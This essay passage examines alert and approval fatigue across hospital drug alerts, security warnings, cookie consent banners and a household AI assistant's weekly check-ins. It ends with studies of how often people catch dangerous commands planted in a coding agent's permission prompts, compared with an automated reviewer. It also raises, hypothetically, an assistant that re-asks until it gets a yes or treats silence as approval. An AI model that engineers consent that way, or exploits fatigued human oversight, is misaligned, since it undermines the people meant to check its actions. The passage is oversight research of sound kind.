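Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. They followed 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might suit an ongoing clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period, ending between 30% and 40%. The trade outlet Health Data Management, in *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, reports that the rate fell from about 50% to 35% and that each period lasted two weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe the same decline as weekly, but a two-week period fits the reported rates better, since eighteen successive falls of 2.7% would reduce 50% to about 31%, and thirty-six would reduce it to 19%.

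The results may differ partly for statistical reasons. The decline that Embi and Leonard found, 2.7% every two weeks, is a slope of about −0.06 a month on the scale that Ancker and colleagues used. Their own estimates for the six reminders ranged from +0.16 to −0.34. With so few reminders and so much scatter, Ancker and colleagues could easily have missed such a gentle decline. The trial alerts also began with a much higher response rate, which had more room to fall.

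The alerts also had different purposes. A vaccination reminder concerns the doctor's own patient, and the next patient may well need the vaccine too. A trial alert is meant to recruit patients for somebody else's research, and a physician who refers the suitable ones in the first weeks has fewer left to refer. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management, a drop of nearly three quarters, while responses fell by less than a third. If physicians had only stopped noticing the alerts, both rates should have fallen in about the same proportion, so those who still responded were declining more often. They may have run out of suitable patients, lost interest in the trial, or learned to click "no" without looking.

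In a London hospital trial, Chen, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, used alerts to invite doctors to enrol patients in a study of fluid restriction for heart failure. A doctor could choose "Yes", "No" or "Dismiss". "Yes" or "No" stopped the alerts for that patient, while "Dismiss" allowed them to return until 48 hours after admission. The software showed 1,191 alerts to 216 clinicians for 145 eligible admissions. Doctors enrolled 23 patients and declined to enrol 28. For the other 94, nobody chose "Yes" or "No" before the 48 hours ended.

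Doctors often clicked "Dismiss" and saw the alert again later, although one click on "No" would have ended the interruptions. This is perhaps because dismissing the alert postpones a decision about the patient and may pass it to a colleague. On days when doctors saw one of these alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. The repeated alerts seem to have achieved little. Patients who joined the trial typically did so after two alerts, but the median eligible patient generated 12, or 6 after the researchers removed one of the triggers.

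### The same alert for new and familiar prescriptions

The best clinical evidence for distinguishing the effects of habituation from those of uninformative prompts comes from a single alert that was useful for some patients and much less useful for others. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some people have gene variants that slow the breakdown of these drugs, which raises the risk of side effects. At Sanford Health, an American hospital group, an alert appears when a doctor prescribes one of the drugs to such a patient. The study covers 2,361 alerts about 978 patients from May 2020 to December 2024.

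Doctors accepted the warning, by changing or dropping the prescription, in 62.6% of cases. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no significant trend. Acceptance varied widely with the patient's prescription history. Doctors accepted 96.1% of alerts about patients who had never had a prescription for one of these drugs. They accepted 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, but only 25.1% when it was more recent.

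Habituation can't easily explain a gap that large, because it should weaken doctors' response to the alert for every patient. A better explanation is that the warning is less useful when the patient has already taken the drug without obvious harm. Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day boundary because it best separated acceptances from overrides in their own data, so it probably exaggerates the contrast a little. The alert also removed the painkiller order by default, so doctors who clicked through without reading might have counted as accepting the warning, which would inflate the 96.1%. But they would have accepted it for familiar prescriptions too, and most doctors didn't. The steady yearly rate is weaker evidence against habituation, because about 500 alerts a year across a hospital group can't have reached any one doctor very often.

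Clinicians can answer an alert quickly and still make an informed decision if it contains one clear point they can act on immediately. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports on an alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it, yet the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% after it. The study had no random assignment, but other advice for sinusitis patients barely changed over the same period, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

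In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* by Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), 20 junior doctors in Australia described reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards recognizing it from its title, colour or layout. Many thought this worked well and didn't feel fatigued by it. Some had started reading alerts again after making a mistake, but the change didn't last. "After a while, you desensitize yourself again," one said. That sounds like habituation, but the doctor's reason was that the alerts hadn't mattered and nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

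The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true alerts as well. A doctor may start dismissing allergy alerts for a good reason and keep doing so by reflex when that reason no longer applies.

Hospitals may be slow to notice that an alert is rarely worth reading, because they don't necessarily judge alerts by whether they help. At the hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), an alert counted as successful if it appeared when it was designed to and gave accurate information. This definition didn't include acceptance rates, clinicians' opinions or patients' outcomes. Staff agreed that there were too many alerts and were reluctant to add more,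 but they seldom changed or retired the old ones.

### When reading pays

The household owner faces a similar choice each Sunday. Let *p* be the base rate of wrong items on her list. Let *d* be the chance that she spots the mistake if she reads the item, *L* the loss that she avoids by spotting it, and *c* the cost of reading. If catching mistakes is her only reason to read, then reading pays when

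*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The time spent reading can be compared with the time lost to a missed mistake. Suppose that reading an item properly takes 20 seconds and that she spots nine mistakes out of ten. If a missed mistake takes her ten minutes to fix, perhaps because she has to cancel a magazine subscription by phone, the break-even base rate is 20 ÷ (0.9 × 600), or 3.7%. Reading is then worth her time only if more than about one item in 27 is wrong. If a missed mistake takes ten hours to fix, such as a lapsed insurance policy that she discovers after a burst pipe, the break-even rate is about 0.06%, or one item in 1,620.

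The same formula gives the smallest loss that makes reading worthwhile at a given base rate:

| Share of items that are wrong | Reading pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 minutes |
| 1% | 37 minutes |
| 0.1% | 6.2 hours |
| 0.01% | 62 hours |

With 20 items a week, reading everything takes about five and a half hours over fifty weeks. If 1% of the items contain mistakes, she catches nine of the year's ten. At 0.1%, she will probably find one mistake or none.

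So the better the assistant gets, the less reason its owner has to read its check-ins. This would be true even if she were fully rested and had never habituated to anything. A more striking layout wouldn't change it, and neither would a hard stop, which is a prompt that blocks the action until she meets some demanding condition. A hard stop makes prompts harder to answer, but it doesn't change how often they are worth reading.

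Improving the assistant can even increase the number of mistakes that go uncorrected. Suppose that the owner loses ten minutes to each uncorrected mistake and that 4% of items are wrong. That is above the break-even rate, so she reads the list and misses a tenth of the mistakes, which leaves 0.4% of items uncorrected. If the assistant then improves until only 3% of items are wrong, reading no longer saves her time. She stops, and the full 3% go through, more than seven times as many as before. She still loses slightly less time overall, an average of 18 seconds per item compared with about 22 when she was reading the list and occasionally missing a mistake. But anyone who judged the check-in by the mistakes it caught would say that it had stopped working.

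The owner can also skim. Suppose a three-second glance catches half the mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, a glance is worthwhile if a mistake would lose the owner more than ten minutes. Reading properly takes 17 seconds longer and raises the chance of catching a mistake to 90%, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the owner more than about 71 minutes. Between those two figures, it makes sense to skim. The junior doctors who recognized alerts by their titles may have been making a similar trade-off.

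The calculation assumes she knows the base rate, but for serious mistakes she can't have learned it from experience. After *n* items with no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. To establish that the rate is below the 0.06% threshold for a ten-hour loss, she would need to read nearly 4,900 items in a row without finding a mistake, which would take more than four and a half years at 20 a week. An owner who stops reading after a good first year may be right to do so for magazine subscriptions, but she doesn't yet have enough evidence to do so for insurance.

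But she can read the insurance items and ignore the subscriptions if the list makes them easy to tell apart. If the assistant gives every item the same one-line format, she has to judge the list by its average item, which isn't worth her time.

People may not follow this calculation closely. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it has proved useful. Under the formula, a person would read every message if the share of useful ones was above the break-even rate, and none if it was below. Someone who matches probabilities would instead read about a tenth of her messages if a tenth had been useful. If she couldn't tell which messages were useful before opening them, she would read only about a tenth of the ones that mattered.

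The formula also leaves out the other purpose of a check-in, keeping the owner familiar with her own affairs. She may gain something from reading that her cousin's gift has gone out as usual, even though nothing is wrong. That gain would be a separate term on the left side of the inequality, and it wouldn't shrink as the assistant became more accurate. But the gain is hard to measure in minutes, and she is unlikely to notice its absence on any particular Sunday.

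### The rational rejection of security advice

Cormac Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known argument of this kind in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that users are right to reject most security advice, because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. Security experts, by contrast, often describe users as lazy because they choose weak passwords and ignore warnings.

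Herley's main example was phishing. Experts tell people to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake site. If each of the roughly 180 million adults then online in the United States spent one minute a day on this, each would spend about six hours a year. At twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, their combined time would be worth nearly $16 billion. Herley put direct losses from phishing at about $60 million a year, so even if the advice prevented all of them, it would cost more than 200 times what it saved. He also argued that practically every certificate warning an ordinary user saw was a false alarm. In the terms used above, *p* was close to zero, so reading a warning was worthwhile only if it took almost no effort.

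The argument depends on averages, so it is weakest where losses are rare and severe. The average loss per person can be small even if a few people lose their savings. Herley's answer was partly that banks reimburse most fraud victims, who then mainly lose the time it takes to sort things out. But reimbursement only moves the loss to the bank, which is the externality in his title. Users save time by ignoring the advice, and the bank pays for any fraud that results.

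Hospitals are similar in that the doctor spends the time reading alerts, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed interaction. A doctor who considered only the effects on themselves would read too little, even if the override seemed reasonable to them. The household owner both spends the time reading and suffers most of the harm from a mistake, so her judgment about whether to read deserves more respect. Her cousin, who depends on the school-fee payments, might disagree. A bank also can't reimburse the owner for two years of decisions she would have made differently.

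### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

So far the chance of spotting a mistake, *d*, has stayed fixed while the base rate changed. In practice, people get worse at finding what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, people gave up on each picture sooner.

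Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. People who have answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row may press the same key again and realize a moment later that they had seen the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people correct their previous answer, and the higher miss rate for rare targets almost disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed the same correction with harder, more realistic baggage images in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, and people still missed many more rare targets than common ones. An "undo" button can therefore help someone who notices a mistake just after clicking, but not someone who never notices it.

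The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

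In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, however, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on the accuracy of 14 readers. This may be partly because their measure of accuracy combined missed abnormalities with false alarms. When something is rare, people demand more evidence before they report it, so they miss more real cases but raise fewer false alarms. A combined measure can therefore stay the same even when people catch a smaller share of real cases.

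These were all searches through pictures, and the Sunday list is text. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) used a task closer to that list, in which people worked through emails and 1%, 5% or 20% of them carried a simulated attack. People were worst at spotting the attacks when only 1% of the emails carried one.

The rare-target effect makes reading the list somewhat less worthwhile for the owner. If she caught 93% of mistakes at a base rate of 1%, reading would be worth her time whenever a mistake would lose her more than 36 minutes. If she caught only 70%, as the people searching for tools did at that rate, the threshold would rise to 48 minutes. The fall in the base rate itself raises the threshold much more. The people in the experiment still found most of the rare tools because they had to look at every picture, whereas the owner can approve her list without looking at it.

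## Consent banners and repeated questions about preferences

Most security warnings and drug alerts have a correct answer, even if it takes an expert to work it out, but much of the Sunday list doesn't, because the answers depend on what the owner wants. The same is true of cookie banners, the boxes that ask website visitors whether the site may track them, usually by storing small files called cookies on their devices.

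### Asking people what they want

EU law requires websites to get consent before they store most cookies. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required this consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) cites a count in which the share of popular European websites with a consent notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% after the GDPR took effect.

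Consent banners resemble check-ins more closely than malware warnings do, because the right answer depends on what the person wants. Some visitors like personalized advertising and others hate it, and neither group is wrong. With both banners and check-ins, any harm from a careless answer comes later and is hard to trace. Someone who lets forty companies track her across the web won't notice any harm that afternoon, so she gets no feedback that might make her read the next banner. The owner who approves a smaller gift without reading the check-in gets no feedback either, unless her cousin complains.

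Questions about preferences have no correct answers, so researchers can't calculate an ordinary catch rate, but they can test indirectly whether people considered their answers. If someone has a settled preference, moving a button shouldn't change their answer. They should also remember roughly what they chose and seldom regret it.

Consent banners are only a partial parallel to an assistant's check-ins. A website usually profits when visitors say yes, and its banner gets in the way of what they came to read. An assistant is supposed to work for its owner, though its developer may also prefer quick approvals.

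### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether people's experience with old dialogs affects how they answer new ones. They showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less willing to agree when the dialog asked politely or when its button labels made it clear that the decision was voluntary, although research in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

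Böhme and Köpsell found that the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the contract people click through when installing software, the more likely users were to accept it blindly. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, they recorded how long users took and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that licence agreements had habituated people to dialogs they had to accept. This would be another case of habituation spreading between messages that look alike, even though these users cared enough about privacy to install a tool for it.

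But they may have learned that refusing is pointless, rather than learned not to pay attention. Software usually won't install unless the user accepts the licence, so someone who has seen hundreds of these agreements knows that reading them rarely gives her a choice, and she may assume the same of a new dialog that looks similar. The experiment varied how closely the dialog resembled a licence agreement, not how many agreements each person had seen, so it can't separate this belief from habituation.

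Utz and colleagues asked 94 website visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline" on a cookie banner. Twenty-eight expected to lose access to the site, and twelve expected the site to carry on as if they had accepted. An owner who thinks her assistant will do the same thing whatever she answers has little reason to read the list in its check-in, even if the list looks new.

### What layout does to the answer

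*SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, points out that most banner studies measure the effect of design. A study that shows each person one banner can't measure how people would respond to their fiftieth, yet the results of these design studies are often taken as evidence of consent fatigue.

In experiments between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues varied the consent notice on a German e-commerce website and recorded the responses of 82,890 visitors, each of whom saw only one design.

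The position of a consent banner alone made a large difference to whether people responded. Among 14,135 visitors, 37.1% clicked on a box in the bottom left corner, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The box probably got more clicks because it covered the text people were trying to read. A check-in from an AI assistant that gets in its owner's way may therefore get more replies, but not more careful ones.

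The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, tested the effect of pre-ticked consent boxes. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box already ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Utz and colleagues compared the results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to other websites. The table covers visitors who accepted everything or declined everything.

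| Where the notice appeared | Accepted, boxes empty | Accepted, boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| German e-commerce website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The Cookiebot websites chose their own settings, so their visitors may have differed in other ways. On the German site, the researchers assigned the designs in rotation, so the difference must come from the preselected ticks. The difference looks smaller if visitors who ignored the notice are included. About 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything with preselection, compared with fewer than 0.1% without it.

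*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 people in which removing the opt-out button from the first page of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the notice was a banner or a barrier that blocked the page made no difference. The researchers also examined 680 British websites that used one of the five most popular consent systems and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law.

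A larger American experiment, reported in *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), found a smaller effect. Hiding the refuse button behind a "settings" link raised acceptance by about 5 percentage points during ordinary browsing and cut refusals by 9.4 points, from a starting rate of 14%. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons had no measurable effect.

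These results apply to the Sunday list if the assistant goes ahead with everything the owner doesn't strike out, because the list is then a form with every box ticked in advance. Most items would probably go through even if she had never seen a check-in before, so a high approval rate in the first week wouldn't be a sign of fatigue.

### The same people over a week of banners

Farronato and colleagues also followed the same people over repeated banners, which makes their experiment the most useful one here. They recruited 563 American adults, who installed a Chrome extension, visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension showed a banner on many of the sites they visited, picked one of six designs at random for each person and site, and passed the person's answer on to the website where it could. Each person saw about 42 banners on average.

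To test for fatigue, the researchers also varied how often banners could appear during the week. One group saw them at most once every 10 minutes and the other at most once every 60 minutes, so banners appeared on 53% of the sites the first group visited and 30% of those the second visited. The two groups answered almost identically. The share of banners closed without an answer was 0.3 percentage points lower in the first group, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

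Over the week, however, the share of banners that people closed without answering rose by 1.7 percentage points a day, while acceptances fell by 0.9 points and refusals by 0.8. Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in the study.

One of their analyses makes repetition look more plausible. It compares each person's behavior over the course of the study and estimates the effects of days in the study and sites visited separately. Closing rose by 2.3 percentage points for every ten additional sites, while the effect of days was small and not significant. Days and sites rise together, so one week of data isn't enough to separate their effects cleanly, but the pattern is what repetition would produce.

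The comparison between the two groups was too weak to rule out an effect of this size. Participants visited about 53 sites during the week, so the frequent group saw roughly 28 banners and the other group 16. If every ten banners raised closing by 2.3 points, the extra 12 would raise it by less than 3 points by the end of the week, well within the margin of error. Both groups had also answered about 20 banners in the first phase, so much of any early decline may already have happened. The experiment shows that nearly doubling the number of banners had no dramatic effect within a week.

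The setting seems to have mattered more. With a neutral design that showed every option, people closed 8% of banners on the assigned sites and 22% during their own browsing. The assigned sites always came first, so repetition may account for part of the increase. People browsing for their own reasons also have something else they want to do, and that alone could make them less patient.

People stopped answering as the week went on, rather than saying yes more often. An owner who tires of her assistant's Sunday list may likewise leave it unopened instead of approving it, and the outcome would then depend entirely on how the assistant treats silence. A log that counted only explicit approvals could show her approval rate falling as she paid less attention.

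### How much a click reveals about a preference

People's stated views about tracking don't match their clicks very well. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper on plain-language banners, cites a survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 34% considered cookie settings important and 76% found banners annoying. It also cites a behavioural study in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% refused everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

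Those figures come from different groups of people, but Farronato and colleagues found a similar gap within one group. Participants who said they placed a high value on privacy refused all cookies only 7 percentage points more often than the others, and were about as likely to accept them all.

The gap doesn't prove that the clicks were mistakes. Someone can value privacy in general and still trust a particular shop. Trust in the website was the most common reason participants gave for accepting, at 38.6%, ahead of convenience at 21.9%. A person may also care about privacy, but not enough to spend several seconds protecting it on every site.

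One better reason to doubt that a click expresses a considered wish is that a little extra effort can change it. When Farronato and colleagues moved the "accept" option behind the settings link, acceptance during ordinary browsing fell by 43 percentage points, from 61%. Opening the settings took about four seconds, so roughly 70% of the acceptances weren't worth four seconds to the people who made them. Similarly, hiding the refuse button removed about two thirds of refusals. Many of these preferences may have been real, but they were weak, and a log of clicks doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

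People also misunderstand what their clicks do. In the same study, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, and 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. On most American websites, closing the banner means accepting. The owner could make the same mistake if she swiped away the Sunday list, thinking this put her decisions on hold, and the assistant treated her silence as permission.

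*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) reports an experiment in which people who saw a highlighted default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often. A designer could test check-ins in the same way, by asking the owner on Tuesday what she approved on Sunday. This test would need no planted errors, and it would also measure whether the check-ins keep her familiar with her own affairs.

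When Utz and colleagues asked visitors why they had clicked, 44 of 61 said the notice annoyed them, 13 said they clicked out of habit, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. People could give several reasons. Annoyance is at least a common reason to click, though very few visitors answered the survey, and those most irritated by banners may have been the most eager to respond.

Clicks can still be informative. Farronato and colleagues combined them with people's beliefs about what closing a banner would do, and estimated what each person had intended. By this measure, 63% of people meant to accept on the assigned sites and 62% during their own browsing, and 30% meant to refuse in both settings. Their preferences looked stable even though the clicks had changed. This correction works for the average of a large group, but it is less useful to an assistant interpreting a single dismissal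 by one owner, unless the assistant has already asked what she means by it.

### The European Union's attempt to reduce banners

In November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to reduce banner fatigue as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026), the Commission wanted to let websites use simple statistical cookies without asking, and to let people refuse tracking everywhere through a browser signal. The first change would remove questions that hardly matter, and the second would let people answer once instead of on every site.

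Google opposed the browser signal in Article 88b of the proposal, arguing that it would tie the law to a "proven-failed architecture". An earlier signal, Do Not Track, did fail, but it relied on websites to comply voluntarily. Its American successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal backing in twelve states, according to Farronato and colleagues.

On 18 June 2026, the Council, which represents the governments of EU member states, removed Article 88b from its version of the package (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and calls Article 88b the only article in the package meant mainly to make life easier for users. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to restore it.

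The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position would require a website to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and would exempt some advertising cookies from consent, such as those that limit how often a person sees the same ad. None of this is law yet, and any part of the text could still change. The European Parliament, which must also agree, expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

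A waiting period does more than reduce annoyance. If a website keeps asking until a visitor accepts and then stops, a single careless yes outweighs any number of refusals. Suppose that someone wants to refuse but absent-mindedly accepts one time in ten. If a website asks her on each of 30 visits, the chance that she accepts at least once is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

With four months between requests, the website can ask only three times a year, and the chance of at least one yes falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An assistant that asks its owner every Sunday whether to drop her contents insurance, and stops asking once she agrees, would have the same bias toward yes. It could eventually get her approval even though she hadn't changed her mind.

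But the rule wouldn't reduce the number of banners people see on their first visit to a site, so someone who visits many new sites each week would still see a lot of them. This is why the choice between waiting periods and a browser signal matters.

### Whether one stored answer can last

Farronato and colleagues estimated how much people would gain from answering once instead of at every site. A banner took 7.34 seconds on average during ordinary browsing. At 53 sites a week, that adds up to about six and a half minutes, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage. Using a model of people's choices, they estimated that a single browser setting would leave each user $3.70 a week better off than the best possible banners would, almost entirely because it saves time. Banners would have to take 0.64 seconds each to do as well. When asked directly, 62.4% of participants preferred a tool that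 answered for them, and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

A single answer may not fit every case, however. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), an earlier draft by the same researchers, argued that one global choice was unlikely to reflect how people's preferences differed between websites. A stored answer can also go out of date. Someone who accepts tracking today may feel differently after an illness, when the sites she visits reveal much more about her.

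Their 2025 version answers the first part of the objection. About 37% of users were in a group more inclined than the others to customize its settings. Even this group came out about $3.30 a week ahead with one setting, because the time it saved was worth more than the closer match to its preferences that it gave up. The stored answer can also be more specific than a single yes or no. The 19 groups want signals that bind each company separately for each purpose, so that a person could refuse advertising in general and still allow one newspaper to measure its audience.

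Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't necessarily keep their answers up to date, because a new click provides new information only if the person thought about it. Someone who closes every banner by reflex spends time on each one, yet her hundredth answer is no more current than her first. A single answer that she considered carefully and can change whenever she likes may represent her better, even though it can go out of date.

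This reply is convincing for cookies, where most people's wishes seem fairly stable and a poor fit does little harm. It is weaker for the household. The Farronato study lasted a week, so it couldn't measure the harm from an answer that had been wrong for two years. The owner's instruction to trim the school-fee gift whenever the reserve ran low may have been sensible when her cousin had a good job, but it would be a bad one after the cousin lost that job. She could change the instruction at any time, but only if she remembered it and noticed that it no longer suited her.

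## What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

Many software developers already answer something like the Sunday list many times a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has since made automated review the default on most plans, but users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Like the household owner, a developer who gets these prompts has delegated a job, is mostly asked about harmless steps, and wants the work to continue.

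Researchers have begun to plant bad actions among an AI agent's approval requests and count how many of the bad actions people reject. People caught about 14% of them in one experiment and about 60% in another.

### Approval rates in everyday use

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes it to approval fatigue. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so refusals had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

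Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone is poor evidence of reflexive approval. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous and users refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, which is the catch rate in Anthropic's own experiment, those catches would make up only 0.07% of all prompts. Nearly all of the remaining 3% that users refused would be harmless actions they turned down for some other reason, such as preferring a different approach. If users stopped catching dangerous actions altogether, the approval rate would rise only from 97% to 97.07%.

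The rise from 93% to 97% therefore can't show that people are catching fewer dangerous actions. Newer models may propose fewer steps that users dislike, users may have grown more tolerant, or the people who refused most often may have switched to another mode. Neither post gives the period or method behind its figure. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they still read some of what they are asked to approve.

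### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment measured the catch rate directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

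The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
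|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. The testers added so little partly because they refused about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to what the three-week experiment with app permissions would predict. There, each additional static warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. Starting from 17%, the same decline over 50 prompts gives

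odds after 50 prompts ≈ (0.17 ÷ 0.83) × e^(−0.027 × 50) ≈ 0.053

which is a catch rate of 5%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since "early" and "50 or more" are rough groups and the app warnings came over days instead of within one session.

The decline may also have another cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before that command. If the number depended on how people worked, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

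Even if repetition caused the whole drop, it would explain only 12 percentage points. Testers who saw the command early still missed it 83% of the time. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" at work. Others may have had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and the machine existed only for the study, like the people who clicked through browser warnings because they felt safe in a laboratory. A tester who read the command, decided it could do no harm there and approved it would count as a miss in Anthropic's results. Asking testers afterwards what the prompt had said would have helped distinguish these people from those who never read it.

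Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it used the experiment in its announcement to justify making the automated reviewer the default for most of its plans. The announcement doesn't list the commands or say who chose them. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer stopped harmless actions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These gaps matter most for the comparison between people and the automated reviewer. The testers' rate of 13.6% doesn't depend on how well the reviewer did, and with 1,053 people the margin of error from chance is only about two points.

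Willison (2026), an independent developer who has often criticized the security of coding agents, responded in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant approvals don't make people behave safely, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that its automated reviewer resists attacks.

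Anthropic's data from real projects are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm, and some of the actions may have run under permissions that users had granted earlier. Still, the figures show that serious harm gets through manual approval when users work on their own code.

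Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice would make sense if people read more carefully when something important is at risk. An experiment in a harmless test environment couldn't show whether they do.

### What developers say about their own care

Developers describe themselves as more careful than these testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the permission questions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous command carefully and refused it, the catch rate would have been more than three times as high.

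The comparison is rough because the two groups included different people, and the practitioners had volunteered for a study of permissions. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more than the 33.6% who admitted becoming less careful over time have done so.

Most practitioners said they looked harder at certain requests, with 76.6% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% for unexpected ones. One interviewee paid "much, much closer attention" to unexpected attempts to write. This may be an efficient way to ration attention, but a developer has to look at a request before recognizing it as dangerous or unexpected. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the command even though it was both dangerous and unexpected.

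Triage works better if people can sort the requests at a glance. Of the practitioners, 25.2% said they focused on the command or the title, and 31.8% checked which file the request named. Someone doing either would notice a request to delete a folder called "tax records" but would miss a harmful step inside a script with an ordinary name.

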